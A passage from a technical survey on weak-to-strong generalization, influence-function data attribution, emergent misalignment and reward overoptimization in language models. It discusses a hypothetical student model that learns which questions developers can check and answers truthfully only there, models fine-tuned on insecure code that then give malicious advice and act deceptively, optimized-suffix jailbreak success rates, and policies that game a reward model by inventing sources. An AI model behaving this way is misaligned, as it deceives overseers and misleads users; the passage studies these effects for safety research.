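Oh, Song and Yun (2025) proved in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that a student can learn something its supervisor cannot represent. Each input has three patches, two with signals about the label and one with noise. Some signals are easy, but others are hard because they appear with either a plus or a minus sign, so a linear network can't use them. The supervisor is a linear convolutional network, and the student is a two-layer convolutional ReLU network whose filters change during training.

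The supervisor has to guess when an input contains only hard signals. When an input contains both an easy signal and a hard one, the supervisor uses the easy signal and labels the input correctly. The student can learn from these correct labels which label the hard signal indicates, and then apply that to inputs where the supervisor guesses.

The theorem for small datasets covers a student that trains until it fits every label, including the wrong ones. Above a certain number of examples, its test error is far below the supervisor's, and below a similar threshold it stays comparable. For large datasets, Oh and colleagues proved that the student reaches near-zero error early in training, when it still contradicts every wrong label. They also observed, but did not prove, that longer training destroys this advantage. With a supervisor that was 85.1% accurate, they saw all three outcomes:

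| Weakly labelled examples | Result |
|---|---|
| 75 | The student fits every label and does about as well as the supervisor |
| 2,000 | The student ends up better than the supervisor |
| 20,000 | The student becomes almost perfect, then deteriorates |

A test on modified handwritten digits gave less clear results. The average gain was −1.4 points with 500 examples, rose to 2.4 points with 1,000, and fell to 0.7 with 2,500. This is the predicted pattern, but there were only five runs, and the student's accuracy often varied between runs by more than the gain.

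The theorem needs enough inputs that contain both kinds of signal. That overlap may matter more than feature learning, because a student with suitable fixed nonlinear features could use it too. Oliveira and Paquette's student had no similar overlap to learn from, since its inputs were spread evenly over a sphere and terms of different degrees were uncorrelated.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) includes pretraining in its model. The correct reward is a sum of several tasks, each of which depends on one direction in the input space. For each task, pretraining has given the student a low-dimensional subspace that contains the right direction, but not the direction itself. A small supervisor has specialized in one of these tasks. The student queries it on inputs drawn almost entirely from that task's subspace and trains its hidden weights on a transformed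 version of the outputs.

Awano and Suzuki proved that many of the student's neurons for this task align with the correct direction, and that the number of queries depends on the dimension of the subspace rather than that of the full input space. In their simulation, the inputs had 1,024 dimensions and the subspace had 128. The target neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 after 10,000 steps, where 1 is perfect, while neurons for another task kept their own direction. With ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels, the target neurons hadn't converged even after 20 million steps, and neurons for the other task had drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction.

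This theory explains how weak labels can bring out knowledge from pretraining, but not how a student corrects its supervisor. The theorem requires a supervisor that is already nearly right about the task, and in it the student's alignment error can't fall below the supervisor's. The student outperforms the supervisor because it keeps its other abilities, which the supervisor never had. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning changes several things at once, since the ordinarily fine-tuned student trains on inputs from the whole space and doesn't transform the labels. Correct answers to the same well-chosen questions would presumably work at least as well as the weak supervisor's. The proof covers only the hidden layer, so it shows that the right features form but not that the final reward is accurate.

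### What language models do

Fixed-feature theory fits some of the experiments well. For a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on frozen activations and saw similar trends to full fine-tuning. They did the same with an image model pretrained without labels. Its supervisor was 56.6% accurate, and the student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%.

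But another of their experiments is outside the scope of any theory with fixed features. They measured how well a linear classifier trained on correct labels could predict the right answer from a model's final activations.

| Model and labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model, linear classifier trained on correct labels | 72% |
| Model first fine-tuned on weak labels, then a linear classifier trained on correct labels | 78% |
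| Model fine-tuned on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on flawed labels made the correct answer easier to extract from the model's features. The classifier on those features was also more accurate than the student's own answers, so the features contained better information than the answers reflected. With frozen features, the first two rows would be identical. Awano and Suzuki's theorem describes a mechanism that could produce such an improvement, although nobody has shown that it operates in language models.

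How well disagreement predicts the gain depends on which labels the student rejects. In a task with two possible answers, every disagreement either corrects the supervisor or introduces a new error, so

$$\text{gain in accuracy}=\text{disagreement}-2\times\text{new errors}.$$

If a supervisor is 70% accurate and the student disagrees with it on 20% of questions, the student's accuracy could be anything from 50% to 90%. The disagreement rate limits how much the student can improve on the supervisor, but measuring the actual improvement requires correct labels.

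In the language tasks, much of the students' disagreement with their supervisors was useful. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to imitate those mistakes. Rewarding confidence improved results mainly by making students copy fewer mistakes. With plain fine-tuning, students still agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If agreement is 80% and the supervisor is 70% accurate, the student has copied errors on at least 10% of the questions.

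Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a bound for classification that doesn't require convexity. It measures errors and disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\big|\text{student's error}-\text{supervisor's error}\big|\le C\sqrt{\text{disagreement}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The bound also limits how much worse the student can get, but it can't distinguish a gain from a loss. A student that imitates closely will be about as good as its supervisor, and Yao and colleagues proved that its confidence will also be about as well or badly calibrated. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to predict which of two answers people consider less harmful, and found that better supervisors produced better students.

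Students copy more of their supervisors' errors when they train longer, as the theories with early stopping predict. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's accuracy rise and then fall within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment recovered about 15 points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment required correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels lost about 10 of those points. In preliminary tests, students also improved more on their supervisors when the supervisors' errors were harder to imitate.

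### When the supervisor is wrong in a consistent way

Human errors may be easy for a language model to imitate, because pretraining on human text teaches it what people tend to believe. Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments could be too optimistic because their students had no comparable pretraining on the outputs of small models.

A stronger student can make the problem worse even with fixed features. Suppose every question has a true answer $T$ and an answer $U$ that raters believe, each coded as $+1$ or $-1$. The two answers match on 85% of questions, and the raters always reward $U$, so their mean squared error is $4\times0.15=0.60$.

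| Student's features | What it learns | Disagreement with raters | Squared error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ only | $0.7\,T$ | 0.51 | 0.09 | 100% |
| $T$ and $U$ | $U$ | 0 | 0.60 | 85% |

Charikar and colleagues' theorem holds in both rows. The student that can also represent its raters' errors copies all of them, and its lack of disagreement could easily be mistaken for a sign of success. Early stopping would help if $T$ were much stronger than $U$ in the student's kernel, because training would first approach $0.7\,T$ and only later move towards $U$. It wouldn't help if $U$ were stronger.

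A guarantee would therefore need an upper limit on the part of the supervisor's error that the student can learn before training stops. Collecting more labels from the same raters doesn't provide one, because averaging 100 independent judgements reduces the variance of random errors a hundredfold but leaves a shared bias unchanged. Oh and colleagues' result depends on the supervisor's errors being random. In their simulation, 30 of every 100 examples contained one hard signal and one easy one, and another 30 contained two hard signals. The supervisor guessed on the second group, so about 60 hard signals came with the right label and 30 with the wrong one. If it had mislabelled the whole second group, those numbers would be reversed, and the student would start by learning the hard signals backwards.

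The missing information has to come from correct labels on questions where the raters are misled. If a developer corrects the labels on a random fraction $c$ of those questions, the student with both features learns $c\,T+(1-c)\,U$. Its answers to those questions are correct only if $c$ exceeds one half, though a smaller fraction is enough if the developer gives the corrected examples extra weight.

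This calculation assumes that the student has no other features. A network that can learn new ones might learn to recognize the kind of question the developer can check. It could then give true answers to those questions and believable answers to the rest, and fit every label perfectly.

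## Tracing behaviour to training data with influence functions

When a finished model behaves badly, its developer wants to know which training examples caused the behaviour. The direct test is to retrain the model without a suspect example and compare the two models, but testing a million examples this way takes a million training runs. **Influence functions**, a tool from robust statistics, use the finished model to estimate the result of each run without retraining.

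### A formula for removing one example

Each training example's loss is multiplied by a data weight, which is normally 1. Setting it to 0 removes the example. An influence function calculates how the trained model changes when one data weight changes slightly, then extrapolates to estimate the effect of removing the example.

Let $L(\theta)=\sum_i\ell_i(\theta)$ be the training loss, $\theta^*$ its minimum, and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives there. If example $i$ gets the data weight $1+\epsilon$, the minimum moves to a new point $\theta(\epsilon)$ at which

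$$\nabla L(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

Differentiating this at $\epsilon=0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*)=0$, so the minimum moves at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$. Let $\varphi(\theta)$ be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. Removal means $\epsilon=-1$, and by the chain rule

$$\varphi(\theta_{-i})-\varphi(\theta^*)\approx\nabla\varphi^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i.$$

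This is an inner product of two gradients, like the NTK, but with $H^{-1}$ between them. $H^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which the loss is nearly flat, because the other examples do little to constrain the parameters in those directions.

Ridge regression with one weight shows how accurate the estimate is. The model predicts $wx$, and the loss is $\tfrac12\sum_i(wx_i-y_i)^2+\tfrac12w^2$. With the four examples below, $H=16$ and the best weight is $w=1$. If $e_i$ is the error on example $i$, the estimated change in $w$ from removing that example is $x_ie_i/16$, and the true change is $x_ie_i/(16-x_i^2)$.

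| Removed example $(x,y)$ | Estimated change in $w$ | Actual change in $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | −0.125 | −0.133 |
| (2, 3) | −0.125 | −0.167 |
| (3, 2) | 0.188 | 0.429 |
| (2, 3) and (3, 2) together | 0.063 | 0.333 |

The estimates have the right signs but are always too small in magnitude, because the formula keeps $H$ fixed, but removing an example lowers $H$. The example (3, 2) contributes 9 of the 16 units of curvature, so its estimate is off by more than half. In a dataset of thousands, one example usually contributes a tiny share of the curvature, so the error in estimating the effect of a single removal is negligible.

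### What the formula estimates in a deep network

The derivation assumes that the loss has one minimum and that training reached it. A deep network's loss has many minima, and developers usually stop training before it reaches one. The matrix $H$ may then have no inverse, so practitioners add a small constant to its diagonal, a step called damping.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each departure from the theory contributes to the mismatch with retraining. Three departures caused most of it. First, retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum, whereas the formula describes a small move from the current one. Second, damping penalizes movement away from the current weights. Third, if training stopped early, continuing without the example mostly shows the effect of more training. The other two,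 the first-order expansion and the approximate inversion of $H$, contributed much less.

They then showed what the damped formula does approximate, the **proximal Bregman response function**. For squared loss, and with $\theta_s$ for the weights where training stopped, it is the $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_j\tfrac12\big(f(x_j;\theta)-f(x_j;\theta_s)\big)^2-\ell_i(\theta)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2.$$

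One makes the finished model worse on example $i$ while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to what they were. The table gives the correlations between influence estimates for handwritten-digit classifiers and three measures of the effect on test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the final weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
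| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG-13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each network had only 20 removals, and the randomness of retraining can easily hide the effect of one example, so the first two columns are noisy. The third is clearly different. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining. That is good enough for finding mislabelled examples, one of the uses they tested, but a developer deciding what to leave out of the next training run needs to know what retraining would do.

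In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) adopted this interpretation and applied the damped formula to language models. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*). They avoided forming $H$ by using an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its block of $H$ from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million.

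### Scores from retraining

The usual test of such methods is the **linear datamodeling score**. Researchers pick many random subsets of the training data and add up the influence scores of the examples in each to predict how a model trained on it will behave. They then train a model on each subset. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over several test inputs, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for example, used 100 random halves of the data. Rank correlation ignores scale, so estimates that were all half the true size would still score 1.

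Some newer methods do not assume that training has reached a minimum. They differentiate through the training run, applying the chain rule at every step to find how the finished model depends on the data weights. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) computes this derivative exactly, but it must save or recompute the run's intermediate states. SOURCE approximates the derivative with less computation by splitting the run into a few segments and treating the curvature and gradients as constant within each.

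*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The researchers retrained the model 400 times. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on models that learned arithmetic from scratch.

| Method | Model and training | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | GPT-2, fine-tuning | 0.98 | Quirke and colleagues |
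| SOURCE | GPT-2, fine-tuning | 0.39 | Quirke and colleagues |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | GPT-2, fine-tuning | 0.26 | Quirke and colleagues |
| Influence functions with compressed gradients (TrackStar) | GPT-2, fine-tuning | 0.18 | Quirke and colleagues |
| MAGIC, whole run | 86 million parameters, from scratch | 0.17 and 0.22 | Lee and colleagues |
| MAGIC, four windows of 100 steps | 152 million parameters, from scratch | 0.86 to 0.99 | Lee and colleagues |

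MAGIC failed on the full run because the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step as it passed backwards through training. Over 30,518 steps, this growth compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, too large for the computer's number format. Clipping the derivative made all the scores finite but left them close to chance. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) likewise found that the learning rate and the length of the run govern the error of related methods.

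Even valid scores apply only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of the same blocks of text correlated with the old one at 0.09 at most. Patterns across whole categories did replicate. Worked examples were more than twice as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks as in the data overall. Removing all worked examples for eight passes through the data left the model unable to solve any of 200 test problems, whereas it solved 148 when the same amount of random data was removed. Findings about a type of data are therefore more trustworthy than findings about a particular document.

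**Bayesian influence functions** also avoid inverting $H$. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) sample many models from a posterior concentrated around the trained weights. The influence of example $i$ on $\varphi$ is then $-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\varphi)$, taken across the samples. If the posterior is Gaussian, its covariance matrix is $H^{-1}$ and the result matches the classical formula, up to the sign convention for adding or removing an example. The method roughly matched EK-FAC on a small image classifier but scored lower on a language model with 14 million parameters, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. On models with billions of parameters, they compared only speed and memory.

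In the largest retraining check here, a single comparison, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on biology text, used MAGIC to find the 10% of tokens that contributed most to its biosecurity knowledge, and retrained without them. The loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

### Linear in the data weights or in the parameters

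All these predictions assume that behaviour changes in proportion to the data weights. Linearized models rest on a different assumption, that outputs change in proportion to the network's parameters, and either assumption can hold without the other.

The ridge regression was exactly linear in its one parameter, yet the estimate for (3, 2) was off by more than half. The opposite case is the earlier two-weight network, whose product $ab$ starts at 0.001 and has a target of 1. Suppose all the training examples agree and share a data weight $\beta$. After training for time $t$, the output is

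$$\frac{1}{1+999\,e^{-2\beta t}}.$$

With $\beta=1$ it reaches 0.5 at time 3.45. Suppose we stop training there and differentiate through the run to predict the effect of removing some of the examples.

| Examples removed | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.327 | 0.334 |
| 50% | −0.36 | 0.03 |

The prediction is good for a small change in the data, although this network is far from linear in its parameters. Its linearized model would have reached an output of only 0.008 by that time, even with all the data. The prediction fails for a large change because learning is abrupt, and a network trained on half the data is still on its plateau at this point. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the window in which the arithmetic skill was first appearing had the lowest of the four scores.

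Most influence functions approximate the true $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the $H$ of the network linearized in its parameters around the trained weights. If fine-tuning is close to linear, this approximation introduces little error, and Sun and Valaee (2026) show in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* that the formula can then be rewritten with the empirical NTK. The computation needed to solve the resulting equations depends on the number of examples and outputs, not the number of parameters.

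Both assumptions become less reliable when a group of examples is removed. Bae and colleagues found that the error of the first-order expansion rose sharply as they removed more data, though it fell as networks got wider, as one would expect if wide networks behave more linearly. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) therefore evaluates group estimates against the full proximal Bregman response, which the damped formula matches only to first order.

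### What the most influential examples contain

A good retraining score doesn't show whether the top-ranked examples are recognizably related to the behaviour. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Grosse and colleagues looked through their top-ranked examples, surface features of the text seemed to affect the ranking more than its meaning did. The 2026 paper ran a controlled test of this.

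Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with and once without the sentences that contain a given grammatical construction or fact. If only the first model learned it, they knew the removed sentences were responsible. For words like "any" and "anymore", which normally need a negation, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%. To isolate the construction's influence, they ranked training sentences by how much more each one supported a correct sentence than a minimally altered wrong one. They then checked how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

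On average the methods favoured the right data, but the hit rate varied. With the best method it was 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", at most 51% for words like "any", and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". A plain keyword search found the reflexives every time. For facts, the rate was no higher than 35%. In the Wikipedia model, two thirds of the top sentences for a fact like "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names. Some of these were fragments such as a city and a date, which rank highly because the method rescales every gradient to the same length.

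Many of the misses were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" lacks a reflexive but could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such indirect evidence matters. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they retrained models without the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it, about 2.5% of the data. For every phenomenon in all five models, accuracy fell more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was about 12 points. The biggest drops were in phenomena the models had barely learned. Each retrained model also reused the original's starting weights and data order, so the sentences might matter less in an independent run.

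For safety work, this means that a search for training examples that resemble the bad behaviour could miss much of what produced it.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In emergent misalignment, the training examples that cause the behaviour look nothing like it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write insecure code without being asked to. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed hostile views on subjects unrelated to programming, while models trained on secure code did not. Because the source of the misalignment is known, it is a good test of whether gradients can be used to trace behaviour back to training data.

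In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored each of Betley's 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how similar its gradient was to the gradients of harmful answers that the misaligned model had given. They left out $H^{-1}$ and used only the last four blocks of the network. The table shows how often a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one, where 0.5 is chance.

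| Model | Gradients before insecure-code training | Gradients after | After, using the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

The connection between the code and the behaviour is strong in one model and weak in the other, and it appears only after training has damaged the model. A developer who screened the code using the original model's gradients would have learned almost nothing.

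The result doesn't establish that training changed the features that link code to harmful advice. These gradients, like those of refusals, depend on the model's prediction errors as well as its features. The fine-tuned model expects insecure code, so it now makes errors on the secure examples, and the resulting gradients oppose what it has just learned. That alone could separate the two sets, even in a linearized model, whose features stay fixed. The experiment also involved no retraining, so it can't show that removing the top-scoring examples would have prevented the misalignment. An earlier study that Quirke and colleagues describe provides better evidence on that point. It traced emergent misalignment to training examples and filtered them out, which reduced the misalignment at least as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text.

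Gradients from before training helped with a less specific problem. Reddy and colleagues scored the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by their similarity to unsafe answers, using a small model that had not been trained on the dataset. They removed the top 20% and fine-tuned three other models on the rest. The success rate of an attack that appends an optimized string to harmful requests fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Having an AI judge pick the 20% to remove made little difference. But when they removed 40% for Llama, the attack succeeded 39% of the time.

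Even before fine-tuning, a model's activations on the test questions contain some information about emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on several hundred harmfulness questions and 1,414 everyday ones. They then fine-tuned the models on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice. A linear regression on features of the original activations explained 20 to 50% of the variation between questions in how well aligned the fine-tuned models' answers were.

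The regression has to be fitted to scores from a model that is already misaligned, so a developer can't use it to tell in advance that a new dataset is dangerous. It could help developers choose which questions to test first, but they would need to check this for each dataset, because how misaligned the model's answers to the same question were depended on its training data.

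## Linear reward models and the dynamics of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has produced, and training changes which answers it produces next. To train a language model on human preferences, developers usually have people compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict their choices. They then train the language model, called the policy at this stage, to produce answers with high predicted reward. (Direct preference optimization combines reward modeling and policy training into one step.) Developers need to know how many comparisons are enough, and how far to trust the reward model on answers unlike those that people compared. Most of the theory on these questions assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features.

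### Rewards from comparisons

The **Bradley–Terry model** converts rewards into choices. If answer $y$ to prompt $x$ has reward $r(x,y)$, people prefer it to $y'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response has a 73% chance if its reward is higher by 1, and a 95% chance if its reward is higher by 3. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so we can learn only differences in reward from comparisons.

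In the linear theory, the reward is $r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a known list of features and $\theta$ is unknown. Fitting $\theta$ to comparisons between responses $y$ and $y'$ is a logistic regression on the feature differences $z=\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')$, and its loss is convex. A comparison with predicted probability $p$ adds $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$ to the curvature of the loss. The data determine $\theta$ well in directions where the total curvature is large and leave it undetermined in directions where the curvature is zero.

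In 2023, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao gave the first bounds on how many comparisons this method needs. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that the reward estimate converges, but a policy trained on it can still fail. A pessimistic method succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant directions. It scores each policy by its lowest expected reward under any $\theta$ that the data have not ruled out, and picks the policy with the highest score.

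Suppose an answer has two features, $a=1$ if it is accurate and $b=1$ if it cites an invented source, and the true reward is $a-3b$. We train a linear reward model on 10,000 comparisons between accurate and inaccurate answers, none of which cite invented sources. This determines the weight on $a$ to within about 0.02. The loss doesn't depend on the weight on $b$, so gradient descent leaves it at its starting value, say 0.2.

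A policy that maximizes the estimated reward will invent a source every time, but the pessimistic policy won't, because the data don't rule out a large penalty for doing so. The pessimistic policy needs no comparisons involving $b$, since the best policy doesn't use $b$. But it would also avoid a useful feature that the comparisons had missed.

In practice, developers more often penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The best policy under this penalty is

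$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where a lower temperature $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose that half the reference policy's answers are accurate and, independently, 1% cite an invented source.

| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Accurate | Invented source | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 50% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
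| 1 | 0.11 | 73% | 1.2% | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 99% | 2.7% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 100% | 6.9% | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 1.69 | 100% | 36% | 1.07 | −0.07 |
| 0.02 | 5.25 | 100% | 99.6% | 1.20 | −1.99 |

The true reward rises and then falls while the estimated reward keeps rising, which is known as **reward overoptimization**. The KL penalty only delays this, because it penalizes departures from the reference policy the same way whether or not the comparisons covered them. Weight decay, which pulls unused weights towards zero, would solve this case. It wouldn't help if invented sources had appeared alongside accuracy and raters had missed them, because the reward model would then split the weight between the two features.

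### When the reward model learns its features

In that example, a developer could see from the list of features that $b$ never varied. A neural reward model learns its own features, and if it has not learned to recognize invented sources, no calculation on those features will reveal the gap.

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) study a simple case in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*. Each input $x$ is a random Gaussian vector in $d$ dimensions representing a prompt and an answer, and the true reward is a single-index target, $\sigma^*(\theta^*\cdot x)$, where $\sigma^*$ is a polynomial bounded above. A two-layer network first learns the hidden direction $\theta^*$. Ridge regression then fits the output weights with the hidden layer fixed. Since the policy will favour high-reward answers, both stages give more weight to high-reward examples. In the first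 stage, an example with observed reward $y$ has weight $e^{y/\beta_1}$.

This weighting also makes the direction easier to find. At the start, a neuron turns towards $\theta^*$ because the label correlates with some polynomial in $\theta^*\cdot x$, and progress is slow if the lowest such degree is high. The weighting in effect replaces the label $y$ with

$$y\,e^{y/\beta_1}=y+\frac{y^2}{\beta_1}+\dots,$$

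and $y^2$ can correlate with a polynomial of lower degree than $y$ does. For example, $\sigma^*(u)=-(u^4-6u^2+3)$ is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below 4, but its square correlates with one of degree 2. Ordinary gradient descent then needs on the order of $d^3$ examples to start aligning with the direction, and the weighted version needs on the order of $\beta_1^2d$. With $d=1{,}000$, that is roughly a billion against a thousand, apart from constants and logarithms. A fixed kernel that treats all directions alike would need about $d^4$.

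Higuchi and colleagues prove that a constant fraction of the neurons find the direction if $\beta_1$ is above a threshold that does not grow with $d$. A few misleading high-reward examples can dominate training if $\beta_1$ is too low, and the useful signal fades if it is very high.

Predicting rewards accurately on average is not enough to produce a good policy. Suppose all answers are equally good, but a reward model overrates one kind of answer by 2, and the reference policy gives that answer 0.1% of the time. The mean squared error is only 0.004, but at $\beta=0.25$ the optimized policy gives the overrated answer 75% of the time.

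An error in the learned direction has a different effect. Let the true reward be $-(\theta^*\cdot x-3)^2$, and let the reward model have the right formula but a direction $w$ whose cosine with $\theta^*$ is $c$. As the temperature falls to zero, the policy settles where $w\cdot x=3$, and its average true reward falls short of the maximum by

$$9(1-c)^2+(1-c^2).$$

The shortfall is 0.02 for $c=0.99$ and 0.72 for $c=0.8$, compared with 10 for the reference policy. Further optimization can't remove it, because the policy is already optimal for the learned reward.

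Higuchi and colleagues' bounds on the policy's loss apply once enough neurons point in nearly the right direction. The bounds separate the effect of errors in the fitted reward from the effect of deploying the policy at a temperature other than the target. Lowering the deployment temperature raises the possible gain but amplifies the reward errors, so only some temperatures are worth using. In the more practical version of the method, an earlier, imperfect reward model supplies the weights for the second stage. That model's errors further narrow the range of useful temperatures, which Higuchi and colleagues propose as one mechanism behind overoptimization.

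The theory shows how learned features can reduce the amount of data a reward model needs. It is less reassuring about missing features, because its Gaussian inputs vary equally in every direction, so it has no counterpart to the invented sources that the comparisons never covered. It also assumes that the labels are noisy rewards rather than comparisons and that the policy is optimized perfectly.

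### Overoptimization as measured

In 2023, Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models on its labels and optimized policies against the proxies. According to Aouad and colleagues, the gold reward rose roughly as $\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the KL divergence from the reference policy, and then declined.

Linear theory explains the rise. For Gaussian inputs and the learned reward $w\cdot x$, with $w$ of length 1, the optimized policy moves the average input by $1/\beta$ along $w$, which gives a KL divergence of $K=1/(2\beta^2)$. If the true reward is $\theta^*\cdot x$, it increases by $c\sqrt{2K}$, where $c$ is again the cosine between the two directions. An error in the direction of $w$ lowers this curve, but the curve keeps rising as long as $c$ is positive. The decline requires errors that matter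 more as optimization continues, such as the invented sources, whose share stayed small until accuracy had almost no room left to improve.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a model with no features at all. Every possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, a prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the responses relevant, and the developer has $M$ comparisons. They prove that no method can gain more than

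$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit in terms of $K$ holds because picking out exceptionally good responses requires moving away from the reference policy. The limit in terms of $M$ holds because at most $2M$ responses appear in the comparisons, and about $2pM$ of them are relevant to a given prompt. The policy can do no better than choose the best of those, since the comparisons give no information about the others.

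With $p=0.01$, 10,000 comparisons support a gain of at most $3.3\sigma$, and a million support at most $4.5\sigma$, so a hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 37%. The useful KL budget rises from 5.3 to 9.9, and exceeding it risks overoptimization with no further gain. A suitable set of comparisons can achieve a gain within a constant factor of the maximum, even when the preferences are noisy.

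Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\ln M$ fitted the gains well, with $R^2$ between 97% and 99%, and clearly better than $M$ or $\sqrt M$. This held across proxy sizes, with noisy preferences, and for two ways of optimizing the policy. It is good quantitative evidence, although a gold model's preferences are more consistent than those of a group of people.

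The fit doesn't refute linear rewards, because the linear theory doesn't predict growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, the two alternatives that were ruled out. If comparisons cover all the relevant features, a linear model's estimate converges and the gain levels off at the limit set by $K$. In the linear model, each comparison informs the estimate for every answer that shares the features, while in the selection model it is informative only about the responses compared. A direct test between the two would be to hold out whole kinds of answers from the comparisons and measure how quickly the proxy becomes more accurate on them.

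### A nearly straight path through the weights

Even with a perfect reward, one would need to know how training changes the policy. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that had learned to reason better through reinforcement learning. For each weight matrix, the researchers kept only the part of the total change $\Delta W$ with the largest singular value, $\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top$, and scaled it up to the magnitude of the whole change. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this replaces 16.8 million numbers with about 8,000. Adding these rank-one updates to the original model gave 99.17% of the fully trained model's performance on average.

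The paper also describes this as over 99% of the gain, but the figure is the rank-one model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80% and the rank-one model scores 79.2%, the ratio is 99%, but the share of the gain recovered is 96%. A 96% share is still large for so small a part of the update. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, did not show the same concentration, and their updates were 10 to 100 times larger.

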